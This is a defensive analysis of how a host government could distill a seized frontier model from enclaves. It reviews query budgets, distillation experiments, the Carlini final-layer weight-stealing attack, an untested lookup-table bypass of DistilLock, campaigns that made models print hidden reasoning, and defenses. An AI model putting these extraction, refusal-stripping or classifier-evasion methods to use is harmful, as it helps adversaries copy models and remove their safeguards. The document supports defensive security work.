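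In the earlier example, honest customers used an average of 1,000 tokens a second on each server. The table shows how many days of use at that rate each enclave's budget would have to cover before a host could collect these amounts.

| Amount of data | Tokens | Server-days at 10,000 tokens a second | Budget needed in each of 20 enclaves | Budget needed in each of 1,000 enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
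| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 | 4 billion | 5 | 2.3 days | 1.1 hours |
| Olmo 3's written examples | 20 billion | 23 | 12 days | 5.6 hours |
| MiniMax's haul, as Epoch AI estimates it | 100 billion | 116 | 58 days | 1.2 days |
| Alibaba's total, at 4,000 tokens per exchange | 604 billion | 699 | 350 days | 7 days |

A one-day budget would keep a host with 20 enclaves below all four amounts, but a three-day budget would let it pass the smallest. On a campus with 1,000 enclaves, a budget of just over an hour would allow as much data as DeepSeek used for R1's smaller versions. To get the same protection at a large site, a developer would need a much smaller budget per enclave and a connection reliable enough to renew it many times a day.

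These comparisons count only the amount of data, not how much a student model learns from each exchange. Four billion tokens from a far stronger teacher, on well-chosen problems, might improve the student more than 100 billion from routine coding sessions.

### What a seizure adds to fake accounts

A government can already get Claude's outputs through proxy services, so the benefit of seizing a server is what it adds to that access.

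A host that seized the server would no longer have to pay for queries. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, 604 billion tokens would cost about $15 million. With 25,000 tokens per exchange, the bill would be about $94 million. Distillers may pay much less than this, since Anthropic reports stolen credit cards and access keys, and the agencies report teams of developers sharing subscriptions. The saving is tiny compared with the multibillion-dollar data center that the host government would be putting at risk.

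Freedom from bans is a somewhat larger advantage. Alibaba had to maintain thousands of accounts and switch between them, and could lose access partway through a job. A host with running enclaves can plan a month's work. It can also repeat a query thousands of times or search for weaknesses without worrying about how the traffic looks.

Keeping queries secret may matter more to a state than to a company. Anthropic could tell which skills each lab wanted, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also saw what the labs' customers were working on, including police surveillance in China and credentials for a Russian government database. A government with a seized server could run queries about weapons or intelligence work that it would never send to an American company.

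A host would gain most by seizing a model that is not on public sale. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the general public can use. Epoch AI notes that developers could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for other labs to keep up through distillation. If a developer ran such a model abroad for a trusted government or company, a seizure would let the host distill a model that fake accounts cannot reach. A host would gain very little by seizing Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model known to run in enclaves on customers' own premises, because the host's companies can already query or surpass it.

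### What the host gives up

A distiller with fake accounts can switch to newer models as they are released, while a seized enclave keeps the version it had when it was seized. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba collected reasoning from both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Zhipu's campaign targeted Opus 4.8.

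A seizure is also much harder to deny. The labs that Anthropic accused could stay silent, and American law gives Washington limited means to respond to them. Export controls do not cover distillation, because "querying it through an API is not exporting the model," as Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told Fortune (2026). After the seizure of a data center full of licensed American chips, however, the developer would close its key server, and Washington could block further chips, spare parts and software. Other foreign companies in the country would have to consider whether their own facilities might be seized next.

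The host could try to delay this by taking control quietly, and might even receive new model versions until the developer noticed. But it would have to keep serving enough of the normal customer traffic to avoid suspicion.

### How quickly a frozen model loses its value

A seized model keeps its abilities, but it loses value because other people can get the same abilities more cheaply and newer models can do more.

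Epoch AI has measured the first effect. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) estimates that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

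The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of the second. SCSP puts the best American model at about 142 in January 2025 and Claude Fable 5, which was out by mid-2026, at 163. That is a rise of about 21 points in roughly a year and a half, or about 14 points a year. The table applies both rates to a model that was the best available when the host seized it.

| Time since the seizure | Cost of buying the same performance elsewhere | Points behind the newest model |
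|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 0 |
| 3 months | 53% | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 28% | 7 |
| 12 months | 8% | 14 |
| 18 months | 2% | 21 |

The cost column applies only if the host can still buy from someone. After a seizure, American companies might refuse to sell to it, so the more useful comparison is with open-weight models, which it could download and run on its own machines. SCSP puts Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 at 158, five points behind Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of about four months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported earlier that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A host that seized the best model on public sale might therefore be ahead of anything available to download by four months to a year.

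Benchmarks probably make this lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models can do well on the tests their makers prepared for but less well in general. Lambert also thinks Chinese labs look closer to the frontier than they are because of how they approach benchmarks.

The host also has to train its student within this period. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a new training run. If the lead lasts four months and collecting the data takes one week, the finished student would have an advantage over free models for about three weeks. Training an existing model on the new data would take less time and leave a longer advantage. Using the seized model directly involves no such delay, so it could be more useful than distillation in the first months.

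A model that was never sold publicly could stay valuable for longer, because it might start well ahead of anything the host could buy or download. At the recent rate of progress, each extra 14 points of lead would add about a year. The host would then have time to distill the model and train a student properly, as long as the enclaves kept responding to queries.

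## Experiments on how much capability a student model gains

A host's gain from a seized model depends on how many exchanges it collects and how much its student learns from each one. Researchers have measured learning per exchange mostly with small students and short problems. The results also depend on what the teacher does for the student.

### Writing answers, grading and creating tasks

In imitation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them, as in the earlier example about discounts. In grading, a form of reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In task creation, the teacher writes problems for the student to practice on, along with tests or hints for checking the answers.

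The campaigns against Claude included all three uses. Zhipu, for example, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests and judge answers, according to Anthropic. Each use requires something different from the enclave.

| Use | What the enclave must return | When the host needs it | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Full answers, preferably with the reasoning | Before the student trains | Saved exchanges |
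| Grading | A score or preference for each attempt | While the student trains | Saved scores |
| Task creation | Problems, with tests or hints | Before the student trains | Tasks it can reuse for any later student |

Grading needs the fewest output tokens but makes the host depend on the enclave for longest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes training an early version for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts. If a teacher had graded every attempt, and each grading took as long as an exchange in the earlier server estimates, 20 enclaves could have done the work in a little over a day. But the student has to write each batch before the teacher can grade it, so some enclaves would have to keep running for the whole training run.

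DeepSeek avoided most of this work. For mathematics and programming, it used simple rules, comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. For open-ended questions, it had an older model, V3, compare each pair of answers four times. It kept 66,000 pairs and used them to train a separate grading model, which then graded answers without V3.

A host could copy this method. The comparisons would require at least 264,000 queries, which would take one server a little over a day at the earlier rate, and the resulting grader would still work after the enclave was gone. The weakness of such a grader is reward hacking, in which the student learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of writing better answers. DeepSeek found that this could happen with longer training, so it used preference-based grades only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

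### Why researchers became less pessimistic about imitation

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained students with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the students had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident tone and its habit of writing lists. On tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, they did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

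Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 20 before imitation training, 15 after training on the broad conversations, and 27 after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble the test. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that stronger starting models would help more than additional imitation data.

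Two studies from January 2025 gave much better results with stronger students and a different kind of data. One was DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models. About 600,000 of its 800,000 examples were for reasoning, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models. DeepSeek obtained these by rejection sampling, generating many answers and keeping only those that passed a check. A host using this method would therefore need more exchanges than it trained on.

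In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on only 1,000 examples. They collected a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for each of 59,000 questions, then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They chose the 1,000 from the rest, covering 50 subjects and favoring long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

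The table compares the resulting models with other students of the same size, using scores that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
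| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 itself | – | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

If DeepSeek's student started at about the level of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, distillation closed about 86 percent of the gap to R1 on AIME and 58 percent on GPQA Diamond. The s1 student came close to its teacher's AIME score of 60.0. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Part of s1's score came from a technique that extended its reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. Without this technique, it scored 50.0.

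Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 examples chosen at random, or by length or variety alone, gave much worse results. Only 53.6 percent of the chosen solutions were correct, so correctness mattered less than one might expect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Muennighoff and colleagues later released a better version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's traces with R1's.

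The students' starting ability probably explains most of the change since 2023. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that 1,000 examples are enough because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights, and the traces teach the student to use it. Gudibande and colleagues described fine-tuning similarly, but their students had less latent ability. The newer training data also contained long worked solutions instead of ordinary chat, and the tests measured reasoning more than recall. The 2023 finding that broad imitation adds few facts may therefore still hold.

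*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's small models by training on checked R1 solutions to mathematics and coding problems. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had found that distillation gave a small model better results than applying the same reinforcement learning to it directly.

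A one-hour budget in each of 20 enclaves would allow 36,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens, far more examples than s1 was trained on. That is less alarming if a set as small as s1's mainly brings out ability the student already has, because it would then do much less for a student that already reasons well, as the best open models now do. A host that starts with one of those models would probably need more data, and data on harder problems.

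### A scaling law for distillation

Even with unlimited queries, the host would eventually gain little from asking more. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many pairs of teachers and students and fitted a formula to the results:

*S* = *T* + *T*^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*T* / (*d*₁ × *U*))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁ × *f*₁) × (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*γ*

- *S* is the student's loss on ordinary text it has not seen, where a lower figure means better predictions.
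- *T* is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text.
- *U* is the loss the student would have reached by training on ordinary text, without a teacher, using the same amount of data.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the student.
- *D* is the number of tokens the student trains on during distillation.
- The other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

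Everything after the first *T* is the gap between student and teacher. More data reduces *B*/*D*^*β* in the last bracket, but with diminishing returns. If *β* were 0.5, for example, the host would need four times as much data to halve this term and 16 times as much to quarter it. With unlimited data the term disappears, but *A*/*N*^*α* remains because it depends only on the student's size. A small student would therefore still fall short of a strong teacher, even if the host could make unlimited queries.

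The middle of the formula describes the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, *T* falls but the gap widens, because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to match. For example, if a better teacher lowers *T* from 2.2 to 2.0 but widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.4 to 2.5. Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students do best with stronger teachers, so a host needs a capable student, and the computing power to train it, to get the full benefit of a frontier teacher.

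They also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation is worthwhile when those are limited and a teacher already exists. A host that seizes a model gets an existing teacher without paying to train it.

The formula describes these patterns better than it predicts the result of any particular seizure. Busbridge and colleagues trained students from scratch, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and gave each student the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token. A host would more likely fine-tune a finished model on text alone. The formula predicts loss on web text, and a small change in that loss could accompany a large change in a skill such as programming.

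### School mathematics from commercial models

Even a small student can learn from the commercial models that a host might want to seize. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on outputs from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For comparison, they also trained the student on questions and final answers without the working.

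| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The large gain on GSM8K probably overstates how much mathematics the student learned. A starting score below 1 percent suggests that the student often failed to put its answer in the expected form, a problem that a few examples could correct. On MATH, training on the commercial models' worked solutions raised the score only 1 to 5 points more than training on final answers alone.

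The choice of teacher made little difference. In the main experiments, an undefended open teacher with seven billion parameters brought the same student to about 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH. The commercial teachers did no better on GSM8K and at most slightly better on MATH. This fits the scaling law's prediction that a small student cannot make use of a much stronger teacher, so the result may not hold for large students.

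Allouah and colleagues call the commercial material "traces" in some places and "summaries" in others. The providers usually hide or shorten the full reasoning, so the student may have learned from condensed versions. If so, condensed reasoning is enough to teach a student something.

### Web tasks that one teacher created, performed and judged

Completing a task on a website takes many actions, so it is closer to the work a host would want a model to do than solving a mathematics problem is. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro for every part of producing the training data. The model generated 250 types of user, explored six test websites, and wrote 3,000 tasks with hints about what success would look like. It then attempted the tasks and used the hints to judge its own attempts. Lù and Reddy trained a student,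 Qwen3.5-9B, on the 2,322 attempts judged successful, which contained 16,353 steps.

The tests covered new tasks on the websites used in training (WebArena) and four benchmarks outside the training set. WorkArena and WorkArena++ use a business platform that the student did not see in training, and the WorkArena++ tasks are longer.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
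|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 26% |
| WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |
| MiniWoB | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 50% |

The gains on an unfamiliar platform suggest that the student learned general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables, and not just the layout of six websites. But it closed a much smaller share of the gap on the longer tasks. Lù and Reddy think larger models have an advantage on such tasks, and an untrained Qwen model three times the student's size did score 18.9 percent on WorkArena++.

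More data brought diminishing returns here too. The student scored 37.0 percent on WebArena with 715 successful attempts, 40.2 percent with 1,430, and 41.5 percent with all 2,322. Lù and Reddy suggest that further progress would need new kinds of tasks or more varied websites. A host could quickly generate thousands of attempts, but the enclave does not supply the realistic software the model would need to practice on.

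Without the teacher's reasoning, the student lost about three-quarters of its gain and scored only 33.6 percent. An enclave that returned actions but no reasoning would therefore have been much less useful for training this student. Training on nearly every attempt, instead of using the teacher's judgments to select among them, also lowered the score, to 37.0 percent.

The quality of the teacher mattered more than the number of examples. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash supplied more steps (22,707) because its failed attempts tended to be long, but students trained on its data did substantially worse. The newest teacher was not always the best. On the map website, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 45.4 percent of tasks, compared with 78.0 percent for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Hosts would benefit from testing a seized model on the tasks they care about before spending a limited query budget on them.

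### Does a foreign teacher work best?

A host may already have a strong model from the same family as its student, and the family's style might be easier for the student to learn. Wang (2026) tested this in *TraceForge* by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on five sets of 5,000 coding examples. The sets used the same prompts but took their answers and reasoning from different sources. In two of the sets, a generator trained on Qwen conversations wrote new reasoning that led to the foreign teacher's answer.

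| Answers from | Reasoning from | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Wang's Qwen-style generator | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | An earlier method, TraceInversion | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Wang's Qwen-style generator | 59.2% | 60.1% |

On both programming tests, the student learned far more from Fable than from the strongest model in its own family. It did even better when the reasoning behind Fable's answers was in Qwen's style. Wang suggests that a familiar style is easier to learn. But Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning was equally familiar and gave much worse results, so the quality of the answers must matter too.

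The large differences are more convincing than the small ones. Wang trained only one student on each set, and the one that learned from Fable's own reasoning fell from 66.5 to 33.5 percent on HumanEval+ during training before recovering to 64.6, so the generator's lead of 3.7 points (six of 164 problems) means little. Its lead of 7.1 points on MBPP+ is stronger evidence, because the generator was ahead there at every checkpoint. Wang also has an interest in the result, since the paper advertises a service that supplies this kind of reasoning.

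The findings suggest that a host could use a seized foreign model to teach its student things that a domestic model cannot. They also suggest that the host might not need the teacher's original reasoning if it can write a good substitute. A poor substitute can work very badly, as TraceInversion's failure in the same experiment shows.

### DistilLock, a system built to lend out a teacher

The existing system closest to a seized teacher is *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which runs a teacher model in an enclave with the developer's consent. It is meant to let customers distill a proprietary model on their own devices without uploading private data or seeing the model's weights. The customer controls the device, the student and the queries, much as a host does.

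The enclaves they used, Intel's SGX, cannot contain a GPU. DistilLock therefore runs most of the model on an ordinary GPU but scrambles its weights. The developer rearranges the rows and columns of each layer with a secret permutation π, and the enclave rearranges each input to match. The two changes cancel out. For an input *x* and a layer's weights *W*,

(*x*π) × (πᵀ*W*) = *xW*

where πᵀ reverses the permutation. Without the enclave's help, the input does not match the weights and the model produces noise. The enclave performs less than 1.2 percent of the total computation.

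Mohanty and colleagues tested two teachers, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and two smaller students. Distillation improved the students' results on tests of common sense when they had authorization from the enclave, but made them worse when they didn't. The researchers also simulated attackers who trained their own copies starting from the scrambled weights. These attackers reached 0.98 times the average accuracy of attackers who knew only the model's architecture, while attackers with the true weights reached 1.69 times that accuracy.

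These results show that the lock can stop someone who lacks permission, but they provide much less evidence about an owner who had permission and then turned hostile. The enclave would keep authorizing that owner's queries, so the owner could distill the teacher for any purpose. DistilLock also gives the student the teacher's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, which carry more information than text. Scrambling the weights does not limit this, but an expiring license or a query budget inside the enclave could.

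The paper's equations also point to a more serious weakness. The enclave sends each rearranged input to the GPU, where the owner can read it. Because the permutation never changes, a given token always produces the same row of numbers. An authorized owner could therefore pass every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 for a Llama 3 model) through the enclave once and save the results in a table. With that table and the scrambled weights, the owner could run the teacher without the enclave and would no longer need to distill it. Mohanty and colleagues did not test this attack. An enclave that includes the GPU avoids the problem because the host can't see the weights or the intermediate results.

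### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the student acquires general reasoning ability, which it can apply to anything it knows about. Having the serving code refuse questions about weapons or hacking may therefore do less to limit the damage from a seizure than a developer hopes.

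Anthropic also found that distillation can significantly improve reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. Its September report doesn't identify the student model or give the number of exchanges, the training method or the scores for either finding. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the dangerous abilities rose slightly or enough to matter, or whether the student already had the relevant knowledge of biology or hacking.

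The explanation is plausible. Lù and Reddy's student model also improved on a platform absent from its training data, although moving from one website to another is a much smaller step than moving from ordinary reasoning to biological weapons. Anthropic's finding is a good reason not to rely on topic filters alone, but it is too vague to help estimate the risk.

Anthropic also says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. This is compatible with a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, in which student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. A student can learn a teacher's polite refusals, but it does not get the separate classifiers around the teacher, and a host that wanted a model without refusals could delete them from the training data.

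### From small students to frontier models

The largest students in the results above had 32 billion parameters, but a government or large company would probably start with a much more capable open model. According to the scaling law, such a student could learn more from a strong teacher. Lù and Reddy saw a similar effect among smaller students. Those with four and nine billion parameters gained 11.1 and 10.5 points on WebArena, while one with two billion gained only 6.1.

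A stronger student also has less left to learn, because it can already solve school mathematics problems and follow instructions. It would not repeat the jump from 1 to 50 percent that Allouah and colleagues saw. The host would have to find problems that the seized model can solve and its own model cannot. These are likely to be long and difficult, with answers that take a lot of work to check.

The evidence is most limited for long tasks. Successful attempts in the web study averaged only seven steps, while a frontier model can work on a software project for hours. If an early mistake ruins the result, a student that copies most steps correctly may still fail. The small gain on WorkArena++ is consistent with this concern, although the nine-billion-parameter student may have been too small for those tasks.

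In studies that reported scores for both student and teacher, students with 9 to 32 billion parameters that learned from Gemini or R1 closed between about a fifth and nine-tenths of the gap to their teachers. As a rough estimate, closing the same share of the five-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index would gain 1 to 4.5 points, or about one to four months of progress at the recent rate. If the seized model were an unreleased one 20 points ahead of Kimi K3, the gain would be 4 to 18 points, or roughly three to fifteen months.

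The calculation assumes that shares measured on single benchmarks also hold for a broad index and for much larger models, which none of these experiments tested. The lower figures seem the safer guide for long tasks, and the higher ones for mathematics and other work whose answers are easy to check.

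## What the serving code lets out, and defenses built into the outputs

In most of those experiments, the student could train on everything the teacher wrote. A developer can withhold some of the model's output from a host, because the serving code controls what leaves protected memory. The host can't alter that code, so its restrictions on output still apply after a seizure, unlike account bans. But the developer can't fix the code afterwards either, so any mistake in it lasts as long as the enclave does.

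The table lists what a language model can return, from the most revealing output to the least.

| Output | What a student can learn from it | What honest customers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | How likely the teacher thought every possible next token was | A measure of the model's confidence in each word |
| Full reasoning trace | Every step, including false starts and corrections | A detailed record for finding out why the model made a mistake |
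| Summary of the reasoning | The main steps | Their remaining view of how the model reached its answer |
| Answer alone | The result, with any working that the answer includes | The service itself |

### Logits and the model's last layer

Before a model writes a token, it converts its logits into probabilities. Ordinary text shows only the token it picked, such as "75" in the earlier discount example. The logits might also show that the teacher gave "75" a probability of 0.9 and "80" a probability of 0.06, from which the student can learn that 80 is the most likely mistake. DistilLock gave its students this information.

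Logits also reveal some of the model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next) and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

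The attack works because the final layer is a single matrix multiplication:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that reaches the final layer, *W* is that layer's weight matrix, and *z* is the list of logits. For ada, *h* has 1,024 numbers and *z* has about 50,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every *z* is a weighted sum of the 1,024 columns of *W*. The responses therefore contain only 1,024 independent directions, however many an attacker collects, and counting those directions gives the model's width.

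For example, if *h* had two numbers and the vocabulary had five tokens, each response would be a list of five scores. After two sufficiently different responses, every further one would be a weighted sum of those two.

The directions also reveal *W* itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix *A*,

*Wh* = (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*h*)

so *W* and *WA* produce the same logits, and the attacker cannot tell which one the model uses.

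The method recovers only the final layer because the earlier layers apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs do not reveal their weights in this way. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. The final layer is also a small part of a large model. It makes up about 0.35 percent of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and a width of 12,288. A host that recovered it would still be very far from having a working copy.

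OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack, to make it harder to reconstruct the full list of logits. A developer could not make such a change to a seized enclave, so the serving code should be written from the start to return only text. A host could still estimate the probabilities of the most likely tokens by asking the same question repeatedly, but this is slow. Measuring a probability of 0.2 with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,600 responses for a single position in the text.

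In 2025, researchers also recovered the weights of small neural networks from an enclave by observing its execution. Limiting the enclave's output would not prevent this attack.

### Hidden reasoning and the campaign against OpenAI

Reasoning traces matter more to a host than logits because they show a student how to work through a problem. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic compared students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, a student trained on the full traces scored 80.4 percent and one trained on the summaries scored 71.8 percent.

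Commercial services commonly show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the full trace. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic's API gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next message. The customer cannot read this copy, but the model can, and an attacker may be able to make the model repeat it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation of this kind. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

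The campaign began with low-level activity on July 1, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, published no technical evidence. It also said other developers' models had the same weakness.

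Spreading the prompts so thinly makes each account look harmless. A host with a seized enclave would not need to do this. At the rate assumed earlier, one server could process 16,000 prompts in under two hours. OpenAI responded by banning accounts, tightening signup, monitoring its network more widely and fixing the flaw. Of these measures, a seized enclave could include only the fix, and only if OpenAI had made it before the seizure.

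### Anthropic's October measures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), says the figure refers to reasoning tokens and quotes the company as saying extraction was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

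Anthropic restricted access to the encrypted reasoning, added classifiers that detect attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the main restriction. When a customer sends a piece of Claude's reasoning back to the API, the API checks that it comes with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request, or drops the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option. Distillers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude print its reasoning. The restriction covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

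On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This stops distillers from moving saved conversations to a new account after a ban. Older Claude models also can't read reasoning from newer ones, so an attacker can't use a less protected model to reveal a better model's reasoning.

The classifiers work in two stages and wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, according to 许. They have caught attempts to disguise the reasoning, such as having Claude translate it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

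These defenses can cause problems for honest customers. Many developers shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through, and Anthropic warns that their software may now produce errors. Dropping the reasoning avoids the errors but can greatly increase the number of tokens the model uses. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

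The claimed reduction is plausible but hard to apply to a seizure. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure combines measures inside and outside the model's serving system. Some distillers may also have moved to other companies' models, which a host with one seized model could not do. Even a 99 percent cut could leave a large campaign with useful data. If that cut applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1.

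### Which of these measures work without the developer's servers?

A developer could build much of this protection into an enclave, though some parts depend on knowing who the customer is.

| Measure | Would it work in a seized enclave? |
|---|---|
| Summaries in place of full traces | Yes, if the program that writes them runs inside the enclave |
| Tying encrypted reasoning to its conversation | Yes. The check needs only a key held in the enclave |
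| Tying reasoning to one account | Only if the serving code identifies customers by their own keys |
| Keeping a model's reasoning from older models | Yes, if each model encrypts its reasoning with a different key |
| Classifiers that detect extraction | Yes, but the developer cannot update them |
| Tighter limits after repeated attempts | Only if the serving code counts the attempts |
| Charging for blocked requests | No |

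An enclave could also keep each conversation's reasoning in protected memory instead of handing it out encrypted, and delete it when the conversation ends. The host would then have no encrypted reasoning to send back or alter. This takes up memory, and a customer who returned after a restart would have to continue without the earlier reasoning.

The developer should encrypt the classifiers' weights along with the model's. The host can read the serving code in advance, and if it could also read the classifiers' weights, it could run its own copy of each classifier and practice evading it before the seizure.

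OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a layered approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), by the software developer O’Shei, explains that the newer safeguards include a check on text the model sends to outside tools. OpenAI also ties reasoning to the messages before it, much as Anthropic does.

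A success rate of 0.2 percent is very low for a customer whose account OpenAI will soon ban, but a host has no account to lose. If every attempt had the same chance and took as long as an ordinary exchange, one server making 216,000 attempts a day would obtain 432 traces a day, and 20 servers would obtain 8,640. The 20 servers would match the 1,000 examples in s1 in about three hours. Real attempts would not be independent, since one approach may work repeatedly while others never do, so the host might get far more than this, or nothing.

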